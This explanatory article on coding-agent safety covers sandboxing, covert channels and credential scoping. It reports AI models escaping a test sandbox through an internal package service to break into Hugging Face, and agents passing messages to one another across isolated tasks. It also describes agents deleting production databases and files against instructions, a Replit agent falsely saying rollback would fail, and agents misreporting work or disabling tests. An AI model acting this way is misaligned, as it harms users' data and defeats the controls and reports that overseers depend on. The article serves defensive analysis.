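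People have worse options when a sandbox is missing or unusable. Wiesen writes that before OpenAI built one for Windows, Codex users there had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or let Codex run everything without restrictions.

Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. In the sample of 10,000 Codex actions described earlier, 92.8% stayed inside the sandbox, which also suggests a large reduction in prompts. Both figures come from the companies that make the products, whose employees may be better at configuring them than most users. Neither figure measures how much damage sandboxing prevented.

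There is less public data on how many people use sandboxes or turn them off. Neither Anthropic's figure for sessions with prompts bypassed nor OpenAI's finding on unexpected deletions shows how many sessions ran without any sandbox.

### Why leaks are harder to prevent than writes

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to let a program work on confidential data without letting it pass the data to anyone else. He pointed out that a program barred from writing to shared files and sending messages could still hide information in the bill for its services, or vary how heavily it used the computer so that another program could detect the pattern. He called the second method a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information.

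Limiting writes is easier than preventing leaks because a write is a specific operation on a specific file, and the operating system can check each one against a list of folders as it happens. To prevent every leak, the operating system would have to control everything about the program that an outsider can observe, including the choice and timing of permitted actions.

A leak also needs very little capacity. An access key made of 40 random letters and digits contains

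40 × log₂ 62 ≈ 238 bits

of information. If a program could convey a single bit with each permitted request, 238 requests would be enough to reveal the whole key, and each might look harmless.

Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which the confined program can't call any other program. Codex comes close to this for network traffic by keeping the network off. The agent then can't install a package or push its work, so developers often permit a few services. The alternative is to keep the secret away from the program. Neither product does this by default, because both let sandboxed commands read almost every file on the computer, though users can hide particular files, including those that hold credentials.

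Lampson proposed a second rule for confined programs that need to call other programs. Any program they call must be either trustworthy or confined itself. A network filter relies on the same condition, because each approved service can use its own access to act on the agent's behalf.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox through a service they had permission to use, then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking an internal test of their ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to an unreleased research model, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol.

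The test environment put each run in its own container and controlled network access separately. Agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service with internet access that OpenAI hosted internally, but the containers were not supposed to contact public package registries directly.

According to OpenAI's technical report, two agents separately escaped their sandbox on 9 July and gained full control of the virtual machine around it. One of them then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent got around the controls by exploiting Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI identifies as the agents' main route to the internet. Artifactory had flaws that OpenAI didn't know about, so it didn't meet Lampson's condition for a program that a confined program may call.

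Artifactory also undermined the separation between agents. OpenAI had meant agents on different tasks to work independently, but the agents left messages for one another in the service and shared what they found. Agents had done the same in May, during earlier training runs, without exploiting any flaw, because the shared credentials OpenAI had given them for installing packages let them write to the service.

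After an outage in early July, OpenAI blocked the routes to the internet that it knew about, and it resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents found a new route the next day. Blocking each route after it is discovered has the same weakness as a deny rule.

A separate boundary failed at Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on the system that processes datasets, then obtained credentials and reached several internal server clusters. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

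The incident is weak evidence of how often a coding agent would escape during ordinary work. The task was to exploit software, some of the test's problems may have had no solution, and OpenAI had left out safeguards that its products use. In a later evaluation of the same kind, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. Still, the incident shows that a capable, persistent model can defeat a sandbox that its designers had tested, and that services inside the boundary need as much scrutiny as the boundary itself.

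After discovering the intrusion, OpenAI moved these research workloads into small virtual machines, removed Artifactory from the environment and at first blocked all outbound network access. It also concluded that it shouldn't assume any single control is fully robust, and that each security goal needs several independent controls.

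## Credentials: what an agent can reach beyond its own machine

A sandbox can stop a command from connecting to a service, but once a request gets through, only the service can refuse it. The service accepts or refuses the request based on a credential, and the agent may be using one that a developer created for something else and forgot about.

### What the service checks

Most online services accept requests from programs through an interface called an API. A request names an operation and its target, such as deleting a particular disk, and includes a token, which is a long secret string. The service looks up whose token it is and what the token permits, then carries out or refuses the request. It doesn't check what the operation is for, so a token created to update a web address can also delete a database if its permissions allow it. Any program that has a copy of the token can use it.

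The standard remedy is least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles. Each user and program should have only the privileges its job requires, so that a mistake or an attack can do less damage. Their paper describes an airline where booking clerks can make and cancel reservations, but only boarding staff can print a flight's passenger list.

Coding agents often have far more privilege than their task needs because of ambient authority, which is power that a program can use without naming it in the request. For example, an agent that runs under a developer's account can usually read the access tokens saved in that account's files, even if nobody gave it those tokens.

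### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about ambient authority at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a system folder, so engineers let it write to any file there. The folder also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that file. It did, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

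Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for both the user and the company and couldn't indicate whose authority it was using for a particular file. Making the compiler reject certain file names wouldn't have solved the problem, since the folder held other sensitive files and some users might have good reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

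Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access a particular object. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a file name, and a user with no access to the billing records would have no ticket for them to give. As Miller, Yee and Shapiro explain in *Capability Myths Demolished*, a capability both identifies a resource and grants access to it, whereas with access lists a program names the resource and the system checks the program's authority separately.

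An agent that obeys instructions planted in a web page is what Hardy called a confused deputy, because the attacker chooses the action and the agent uses the user's credentials to carry it out. An agent can also choose the wrong target without an attacker, as happened in the PocketOS case.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database that PocketOS's customers depended on, which was hosted by Railway. PocketOS's founder published a detailed account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway published its own on 28 April (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

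According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate set-up for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a storage disk) on Railway. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway's API a single request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

Published accounts differ on how the agent got the token. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the customer's AI was "granted" a token with full permissions. The Freedom of the Press Foundation also wrote that the developer gave the model access to production. But Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the agent found the token in a file on the user's machine. Crane had created it to add and remove custom web domains and didn't know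 it could delete volumes. Abdelwahab confirms that it was an account token, the broadest kind Railway offers.

Some reports also name the wrong maker of Cursor. Leib attributes it to Railway, and Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* (2026) attributes it to Anthropic. Fortune identifies its maker as Anysphere. Crane describes Cursor and Railway as separate vendors and Anthropic as the model's supplier, and Abdelwahab lists Cursor among the outside products that can connect to Railway.

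The agent was given written rules that should have discouraged the deletion. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it quoted an instruction never to run destructive Git commands unless the user explicitly asks. Crane says the rules it cited match both Cursor's instructions to the model and PocketOS's project rules. The wording of the quoted rule doesn't cover a request to a hosting company, although its purpose clearly does.

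The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It gave this explanation afterward, so the explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. If the guess was real, Railway couldn't have detected it, because the request named a volume and the token covered every volume in the account. Crane doesn't mention whether Cursor was set to run commands without asking, so it is unclear whether an approval prompt could have stopped the request.

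Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately. The company's web dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the API did not. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that deletion through the API was permanent. Eleven days earlier, a customer had reported deleting the wrong production volume with the same API operation (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the API had no grace period. This customer's mistake suggests that the API was dangerous for people too, although Abdelwahab argues that agents lack a person's sense of what production means.

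PocketOS also lost access to the volume's backups. Railway's *Backups* states that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and another customer had asked about this risk before the incident (tlonny, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*). The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday, as drivers arrived to collect their cars, Crane helped rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours (Farrant, 2026).

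Railway eventually recovered the data. It keeps disaster backups at a separate location, whether or not a customer has set up backups, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane and Cooper both told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. But Crane had publicly alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later still didn't know whether recovery was possible.

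### Which change would have prevented the loss?

Delayed deletion is the most convincing answer, because it works regardless of which token the agent finds or what mistake it makes. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before removing a deleted volume and emailed the customer a link to restore it. Within days of the incident, Railway extended this delay to the API and began delaying backup deletion too. With the delay in place, the rental companies would still have lost access for a while, but probably for much less than 30 hours, because Crane noticed the deletion almost immediately.

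The delay confused one customer, who saw a deleted volume still listed, assumed the deletion had failed and kept repeating it (meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*). In another forum thread, Railway's support bot told a customer that nobody could shorten the wait (*Detached volume cannot be deleted*, 2026). This is inconvenient for anyone who needs to erase data quickly, but it also means an agent can't skip the delay.

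Delaying a deletion helps only if someone notices the mistake before the deletion becomes permanent. With a live booking system, someone almost certainly would. But if people open an archive only twice a year, at random times, the chance that anyone opens it in a given 48 hours is about 1%, so its owner would depend on the warning email.

The delay also doesn't cover every way of destroying data. A May 2026 reply to *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) indicated that deleting a volume had a grace period but wiping one did not. An agent could also delete database tables without deleting the volume.

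A narrower token is a less certain remedy. Railway's *Public API* describes three kinds that a user can create:

| Token | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything its owner can access | Yes, and it did |
| Workspace | One workspace | Yes, if production was in that workspace |
| Project | One environment in one project | Presumably, if that environment was production |

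In January 2026, Railway's *Public API Reference* already described project tokens limited to one environment, so Crane was partly wrong to write that nobody could limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Crane was right about operations, because none of the three kinds of token could permit changes to domains while forbidding volume deletion.

Abdelwahab writes that the right scope existed but Railway's set-up process didn't make it obvious. Railway may not have offered the right scope, though. If the domains belonged to PocketOS's live service, as seems likely, a token for managing them had to cover production. A project token for staging would have prevented the deletion, but Crane couldn't have used it to manage those domains. A token limited to domain changes would have allowed that work and still prevented the deletion.

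Narrow tokens also make ordinary tasks fail. A customer whose workspace token didn't work learned on Railway's forum that the task required an account token (jjao, in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*). After a few such errors, a developer may well create the broadest token and keep using it. In a thread started by mariocodesforfun, another customer asked for read-only API tokens to use with AI agents.

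Keeping production credentials out of the agent's reach would have prevented the deletion. A team can do this by giving the agent its own account with a limited role, or by keeping production tokens on a different machine. Railway also lets administrators restrict an environment so that other members can deploy to it but can't see its settings or logs. However, someone then has to switch accounts for production work, and an agent that can't read the live system's logs is less useful when that system breaks. Separating access is also harder for a company as small as PocketOS, where the same person may do both development and production work.

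Independent backups would have limited the loss, though they wouldn't have prevented the deletion or the outage. Railway recommends exporting a database's contents separately because its volume backups don't protect against deleting the volume. With a daily export stored elsewhere, PocketOS would have lost at most one day of changes, and half a day on average, instead of facing a three-month gap. Exports take storage and staff time, since someone has to check that they can be restored. They also have to be beyond the reach of any token the agent might find.

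Crane also wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or answering a text message or email. An agent that can write the request can also supply the name, so typing it wouldn't be enough. A message to Crane's phone would probably have prevented the deletion, since Crane hadn't asked for anything to be deleted.

But requiring confirmation would interrupt scripts that legitimately delete test databases overnight. Abdelwahab notes that automated jobs rely on the API to act on any valid request. If every deletion required confirmation, people might also start confirming without reading, as they do with approval prompts. Requiring it only for production volumes would reduce both problems, provided the service can identify those volumes.

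### How services now give agents access

Many services now offer agents temporary access to selected resources. They often use OAuth, a set of Internet Engineering Task Force standards that lets a user log in through a browser and approve a program's access without giving it a password. The standards describe how a program requests and receives a token, but each service decides what its tokens permit.

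Railway uses OAuth for a server that lets coding agents manage projects through a fixed set of tools. The user chooses which workspaces or projects to share, and the agent never gets more access than the user has. According to Railway's authentication guide, access tokens expire after one hour, but a program can also receive a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens without another login.

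An expiry time mainly helps with forgotten tokens. If the file at PocketOS had contained a one-hour token, the token would almost certainly have expired before the agent found it. But an agent with a valid token can do damage in well under an hour, since the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

When a Railway user revokes an agent's OAuth access, the agent can't get new tokens, but a token it already has can keep working for up to an hour. Miller and colleagues describe a way to cut off access immediately. The owner gives a program access to an intermediary instead of the resource, and can later stop the intermediary from forwarding requests. A server that keeps the real credential and makes requests on the agent's behalf can cut off the agent's access in the same way.

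If an agent has its own identity, a team can revoke the agent's access without locking out a developer, and can tell the agent's actions from the developer's in logs. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), for example, introduced login keys that belong to a workspace, so automated jobs no longer have to log in as a particular person.

Railway's access groups limit which projects people can see, but Railway warns that they don't change what existing workspace tokens can reach. For agents on a user's own machine, Railway recommends its command-line program. That program saves a login session on the machine, so an agent may be able to find a working credential on disk.

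The agent server's predefined tools limit only requests that go through that server. An agent could still find a token and call the API directly, as the agent at PocketOS did. Abdelwahab therefore overstates the tools' protection in writing that they make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

No published work appears to measure how much short-lived tokens, narrower access or separate identities reduce damage from coding agents. Railway could provide some evidence by reporting how many API deletions customers have reversed since it introduced the delay, though it doesn't appear to have done so.

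Dhuri's experiment is the closest to the situation at PocketOS, because some agents could find a more powerful credential after their own failed. But Dhuri didn't vary how long that credential lasted or what it permitted, so the experiment can't show how much a narrower token would have helped.

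## What session records and failure reports show

Researchers choose the tasks in experiments and benchmarks, often because agents are likely to go wrong in them. Records of real sessions show what goes wrong while developers do their own work, and public failure reports describe accidents that may be too rare to appear in a sample of sessions. Neither source shows how often a rule applied and the agent followed it.

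### What developers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. The developers had either committed their chat histories to public projects or opted in to public logging. About 12,200 sessions took place in an editor such as Cursor and 8,300 with a command-line agent, usually Claude Code.

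The researchers looked for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed possible episodes with supporting quotations. In a second pass, it discarded episodes that the quotations didn't support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

GPT-5.4 then labelled the kind of failure in each episode. The columns add up to more than 100% because an episode could have several labels.

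| Kind of failure | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a developer's constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread the request | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

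Some of the constraints that agents violated were much less serious than security rules. Developers complained when agents ignored requests to reuse an existing to-do list or keep a script short. Some had told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, but it kept asking, which made it more cautious than they wanted.

The category is also applied more loosely than its definition allows, since the definition requires an explicit constraint. In the example Tang and colleagues use to illustrate it, an agent repeatedly changed cloud settings in ways that destroyed user accounts or threatened to. They write that the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss was visible, so the developer apparently hadn't stated it beforehand.

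The researchers attribute 73.7% of the broken constraints to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. They use this category for cases that fit no more specific cause, so it doesn't explain much. They attribute only 4.3% of all episodes to lost context, but this may understate the effect of compaction and similar losses. A chat log doesn't normally show which rules files the harness had loaded, so an episode in which a rule never reached the model could easily look like disobedience.

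### Why 38.3% is not a failure rate

The 38.3% is a share of complaints, and it can't be converted into a compliance rate because nobody counted how often a rule applied. Suppose the agent broke a rule 100 times, and developers objected to all 100 violations and to 161 other failures. Broken constraints would make up 38.3% of complaints whether rules had applied 10,000 times, a violation rate of 1%, or 1,000 times, a violation rate of 10%.

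Complaints also leave out violations that nobody noticed, or that the developer fixed without mentioning. Tang and colleagues point out that developers are more likely to object to a broken constraint than to a small coding error, which they may correct in the editor. This probably makes the share of broken constraints look larger than it is.

The comparison between editors and the command line also depends on the denominator. The first row below comes from the paper, and the others are approximate, calculated from its counts and rates.

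| Broken constraints | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| As a share of episodes | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Per 100 sessions | 28 | 34 |
| Per 100 developer messages | 4.3 | 2.5 |

Command-line agents do worse on the first two measures and better on the third. Command-line sessions contain more messages, and the agent may also do more work in response to each one. The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so none of the three measures shows that the command line itself makes agents less obedient.

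### A growing share of a shrinking total

Developers objected less often between February 2025 and April 2026, with the fitted rate falling each month by about eight episodes per 1,000 developer messages. Broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of these episodes.

Both trends can occur together if other failures decline faster than broken constraints. Suppose 1,000 messages once produced 100 episodes, including 30 broken constraints, and now produce 50, including 20 broken constraints. The agent breaks a third fewer constraints, but broken constraints have risen from 30% to 40% of episodes because other failures fell from 70 to 30.

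Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards correct code, which tests can measure, more than it rewards respect for a developer's constraints. That is plausible, but developers may also be giving agents more constraints to break, since Chakrabarti found that instruction files tend to grow. Developers may also start to notice an agent's conduct once they no longer have to complain about broken code. The share rose in both editor and command-line sessions, so the growing use of command-line agents can't fully explain the increase.

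Episodes also tended to recur within a repository. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in that repository had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. An uncorrected problem, such as a misleading line in a rules file, could cause this. But some projects are harder and some developers complain more readily, which would produce the same pattern.

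### How much damage the agents did

In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% involved damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Eleven episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse. For example, agents finalised a release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work.

Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one per 1,900, but this is a rough estimate. GPT-5.4 matched the experts' judgement of severity in only 64% of the cases they checked. The researchers repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8 and report that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes, but that could still be almost 30 times the original rate. The sample also leaves out private projects, where agents are more likely to have access to a company's live systems.

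The number is low partly because developers stopped the agent in time, and Tang and colleagues warn that it doesn't prove agents are safe. They also found that the developer had to push back in 91.5% of the episodes with a visible resolution. That percentage is limited evidence because only 9.3% of episodes had a visible resolution. The data also usually wouldn't include cases where an agent noticed and fixed its own mistake before anyone objected.

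Developers can't object to misconduct they don't see, but researchers can look for it by having a model read whole transcripts. This finds serious cases in a small share of real sessions, such as agents merging changes without authorisation, disabling a test without mentioning it, or reporting a success that their own tool results contradict. The model can misjudge a transcript, for example if the user gave permission outside the chat.

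### What people report in public

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected failures from a much larger but less detailed source. They used a model to search 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026 for accounts of agents handling a task in a way the user hadn't expected. They found 4,367 such posts describing 6,623 failures, which they sorted into 23 categories.

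The most common complaint was that an agent kept running without making progress (15.4% of reported failures), followed by agents ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) and departing from an expected course, such as an agreed plan (11.5%). Agents did work outside the task in 7.5% of reported failures, took a consequential step without asking in 4.2%, and bypassed a security control in 1.3%.

The researchers also tested whether the number of reports reflects how often people experience a failure. They asked 73 experienced users about five categories each, illustrating every category with a short scenario. The ranking by Reddit reports had almost no correlation with the ranking by experience (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). Excessive flattery and bypassed security controls each made up 1.3% of the Reddit failures, but 13 of 16 people had experienced excessive flattery and 5 of 17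 had experienced bypassed controls. The ranking by experience is itself imprecise because so few people were asked about each category.

Asking people to remember failures didn't work well either. Before participants saw any scenarios, their own examples covered only 14 of the 23 categories, although at least one participant had experienced each category. Participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. If they were right, complaints will tend to miss those failures.

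A group of failures that includes ignored instructions and abandoned plans fell from 31.4% to 20.7% of Reddit reports over the 18 months. This does not necessarily contradict the growing share of broken constraints in the session records, because the two studies define their categories differently. Reddit complaints about wasted time and money also grew, which pushed the other shares down. Neither trend shows whether an agent today is more or less likely to break a given rule.

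Mittal and colleagues also asked what people would do after a failure. The most common lasting remedy was changing the instructions, at 36% of answers. Participants who had never experienced a failure more often suggested changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one favoured new instructions and checking the work themselves. The preference for new instructions may be one reason rules files grow, although people tended to suggest permission changes when an agent had exceeded its authority.

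### Replit, July 2025

A single incident can show which limits were in place and why they didn't prevent the damage. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, which also hosts the apps its agent builds. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but the rollback worked.

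The agent broke a rule that clearly applied. The freeze was only an instruction, and nothing separated the development database from the one the live app used. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion, so Lemkin isn't the only source for the basic facts. Replit then began separating development and production databases, which limits the damage if an agent ignores a freeze.

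### Two production databases, July 2026

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test environment. The developer had given the agent unrestricted permissions, and backups restored only part of the data.

A rule such as "never change the production database" might not have helped, because the agent thought it was working on a test database and would have broken the rule without meaning to. As in the PocketOS case, a credential valid only for the test database would have blocked access to the production database regardless of what the agent believed.

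The same month, the developer Bruno Lemos wrote on X that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted an entire production database (quoted in 李, 2026, *大模型安全拉响警报*). Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, adds that the model had decided on its own to run "destructive integration tests", and that Codex was in full-access mode without a sandbox. The default sandbox turns the network off, so it would have blocked a connection to a remote database. It isn't clear whether Lemos had given the agent any rule about the database, and the evidence for the loss is Lemos's own account.

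OpenAI had recorded similar behaviour before it released the model. According to 李, OpenAI warned in the system card (a document describing a model's tests and risks) that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to treat an action as permitted unless the user had clearly forbidden it. In one example, a user asked the agent to delete three virtual machines named 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find them, so it deleted 5, 6 and 7, and later reported that uncommitted work on one of them might be lost.

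The user in that example hadn't written "don't delete any other machines", and few people would think to. The request implied that limit, but an agent that obeys only explicit prohibitions will miss it. The same mistake would explain Lemos's case, but Lemos's post isn't enough to confirm it.

Other users reported in July that GPT-5.6 had deleted their personal files. Willison quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who based his explanation on a handful of cases. Sottiaux said the model tried to create a temporary folder by changing HOME, a setting that holds the home folder's location, and then mistakenly deleted the real home folder. According to Jucan (2026), in *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*, OpenAI called such deletions rare, good-faith mistakes. A rule that matched patterns in the command's text could have missed the danger, because what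 the command deleted depended on the value of HOME when it ran.

### The 48,000 files, September 2026

The best-documented of these cases involved a developer named Craig, who was using Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), Craig had told the agent to edit a copy of the project and leave the live files alone. The first 10 of the 11 repair tasks went well.

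In *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, Antipov (2026) describes an agent whose last task was to rebuild a mirror. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The agent's script followed them and deleted the files there.

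The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 to the live project. The script also destroyed the stored versions in the project's `.git` folder that Git would have needed to restore the files. The developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server.

The instruction to leave the live files alone covered this harm, and the agent seems to have been trying to follow it, but it misjudged what its script would do. Repeating the instruction or wording it more strongly would probably have made no difference, because the agent apparently believed it was deleting only the mirror.

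Claude Code's sandbox works on Windows only in WSL2, so it may not have been available. Even in WSL2, its default settings might not have protected files inside the project. The developer would have needed a sandbox that made the live files read-only and let the script write only to the mirror. The Codex sandbox makes `.git` read-only, which would have preserved the commit history but not uncommitted work.

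An approval prompt would have helped only if the developer had noticed that the script followed junctions, while a backup on another machine would have helped either way. The account of the loss comes from the developer, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed how much was lost.

### A missing Documents folder, September 2026

In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reported that everything in the Documents folder on a friend's Mac disappeared except a folder that Codex had created. This happened on 22 September 2026, the day the friend first installed and used the Codex desktop app. The loss doesn't fit the pattern of agents running without a sandbox, because the session log reportedly showed a mode called workspace-write, in which the sandbox lets commands write to the working folder but not to most of the disk.

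If Codex deleted the files, either the sandbox failed or someone had chosen the whole Documents folder as the working folder, in which case the sandbox would have allowed the deletion as designed. But something else that happened that day, such as a change to a cloud backup service, might have caused the loss. The report is second-hand, and the fact that Codex was installed on the day of the loss is only circumstantial evidence.

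| Incident | Limits in place | Missing or switched off | The rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | Written code freeze | Separate production database | Broken | User's account, deletion acknowledged by Replit |
| Claude Opus 5 database | Backups, which restored part of the data | Restricted permissions | Misapplied, if there was one | Press report |
| Lemos's database | Unclear | Sandbox | Unclear | One user's account |
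| 48,218 files | Written instruction, separate mirror | Sandbox, current remote copy | Broken by a mistaken script | One user's account |
| Documents folder | Sandbox, reportedly | Unclear | Unclear | Second-hand account |

### Many articles, one account

News coverage can make a single report look better supported than it is. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relies on Craig's Reddit post, which is no longer available. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and InternetUA both cite TechRadar, so all three articles rely on one developer's account of the incident.

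Detailed technical evidence can also point to the wrong cause. In March 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code was silently erasing uncommitted changes every ten minutes. The developer had found more than 95 resets at exact intervals, reproduced the loss, and concluded from monitoring that Claude Code was the only program touching the repository. *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) called this evidence thorough and repeated the developer's claim as fact.

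The cause was a tool that the developer had built and left running for a test. It reset the folder to match the remote copy each time it checked for changes. Switching off Claude Code for ten minutes would have shown that the resets continued without it. Most people who lose files in a single deletion can't test whether the agent is responsible this way, because the deletion doesn't repeat.

### Why an apology is not an explanation

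After the deletion in September, the agent told Craig to stop and read its message, and admitted that it had broken something. The message was useful because the developer learned of the damage promptly, but it isn't evidence of why the agent made the mistake.

When a user asks an agent to explain itself, the model writes a new explanation based on the conversation. It may be able to quote the command it ran and the rule it broke, but it has no record of the computation that produced the command. The user's question can also shape the answer. If someone asks why the agent ignored an instruction, the agent may say that it ignored it, even if it had tried to follow the instruction and misjudged a folder.

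An agent's reassurances are also unreliable. Zhong and colleagues cite a report in which an agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. In the session records, agents misreported their own work in more than a fifth of the episodes. The recorded commands and their results are better evidence than the agent's own messages, although they may leave out what another program did at the same time.

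### What a collection of incidents can't count

Vaughan wrote in July 2026 that every reported GPT-5.6 deletion had happened in full-access mode without a sandbox. OpenAI itself found only that this was "most commonly" the case. The later report from the Mac, if accurate, describes an exception involving Codex, though perhaps with a different model.

Even a perfect pattern wouldn't by itself prove that the sandbox helps, because the result also depends on how many sessions run without one. Suppose the sandbox made no difference and 90% of sessions ran without it. Five incidents would then all come from unsandboxed sessions 59% of the time:

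0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

If only 25% of sessions ran without a sandbox, the same pattern would occur by chance about one time in 1,000. The real share for Codex isn't public, so the best reason to think the sandbox would have prevented these deletions is still how it works.

An incident rate requires two more unknown numbers:

incidents per session = reports ÷ (share of incidents that people report × number of sessions).

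A product's popularity and its users' habits both affect how many reports it receives. Five reports could come from five incidents in ten million sessions, or from 5,000 incidents in one million sessions if people report only one incident in 1,000. Lemos wrote that no other model had ever done this, but one developer's experience can't show that other models are safer.

Public collections of failure reports can't give a miss rate either, because a sandbox that prevents a deletion usually leaves nothing to report except an error message. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions uses more data but also leaves out uneventful sessions.

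Incidents are more useful for finding weaknesses that a developer can then test. Based on the September case, researchers could set up a disposable project whose mirror contains junctions, ask several agents to rebuild the mirror under different instructions and sandbox settings, and count how often the original files survive. AuthorizationBench has already turned documented failures into tests, and its results include the successful runs that public reports leave out.
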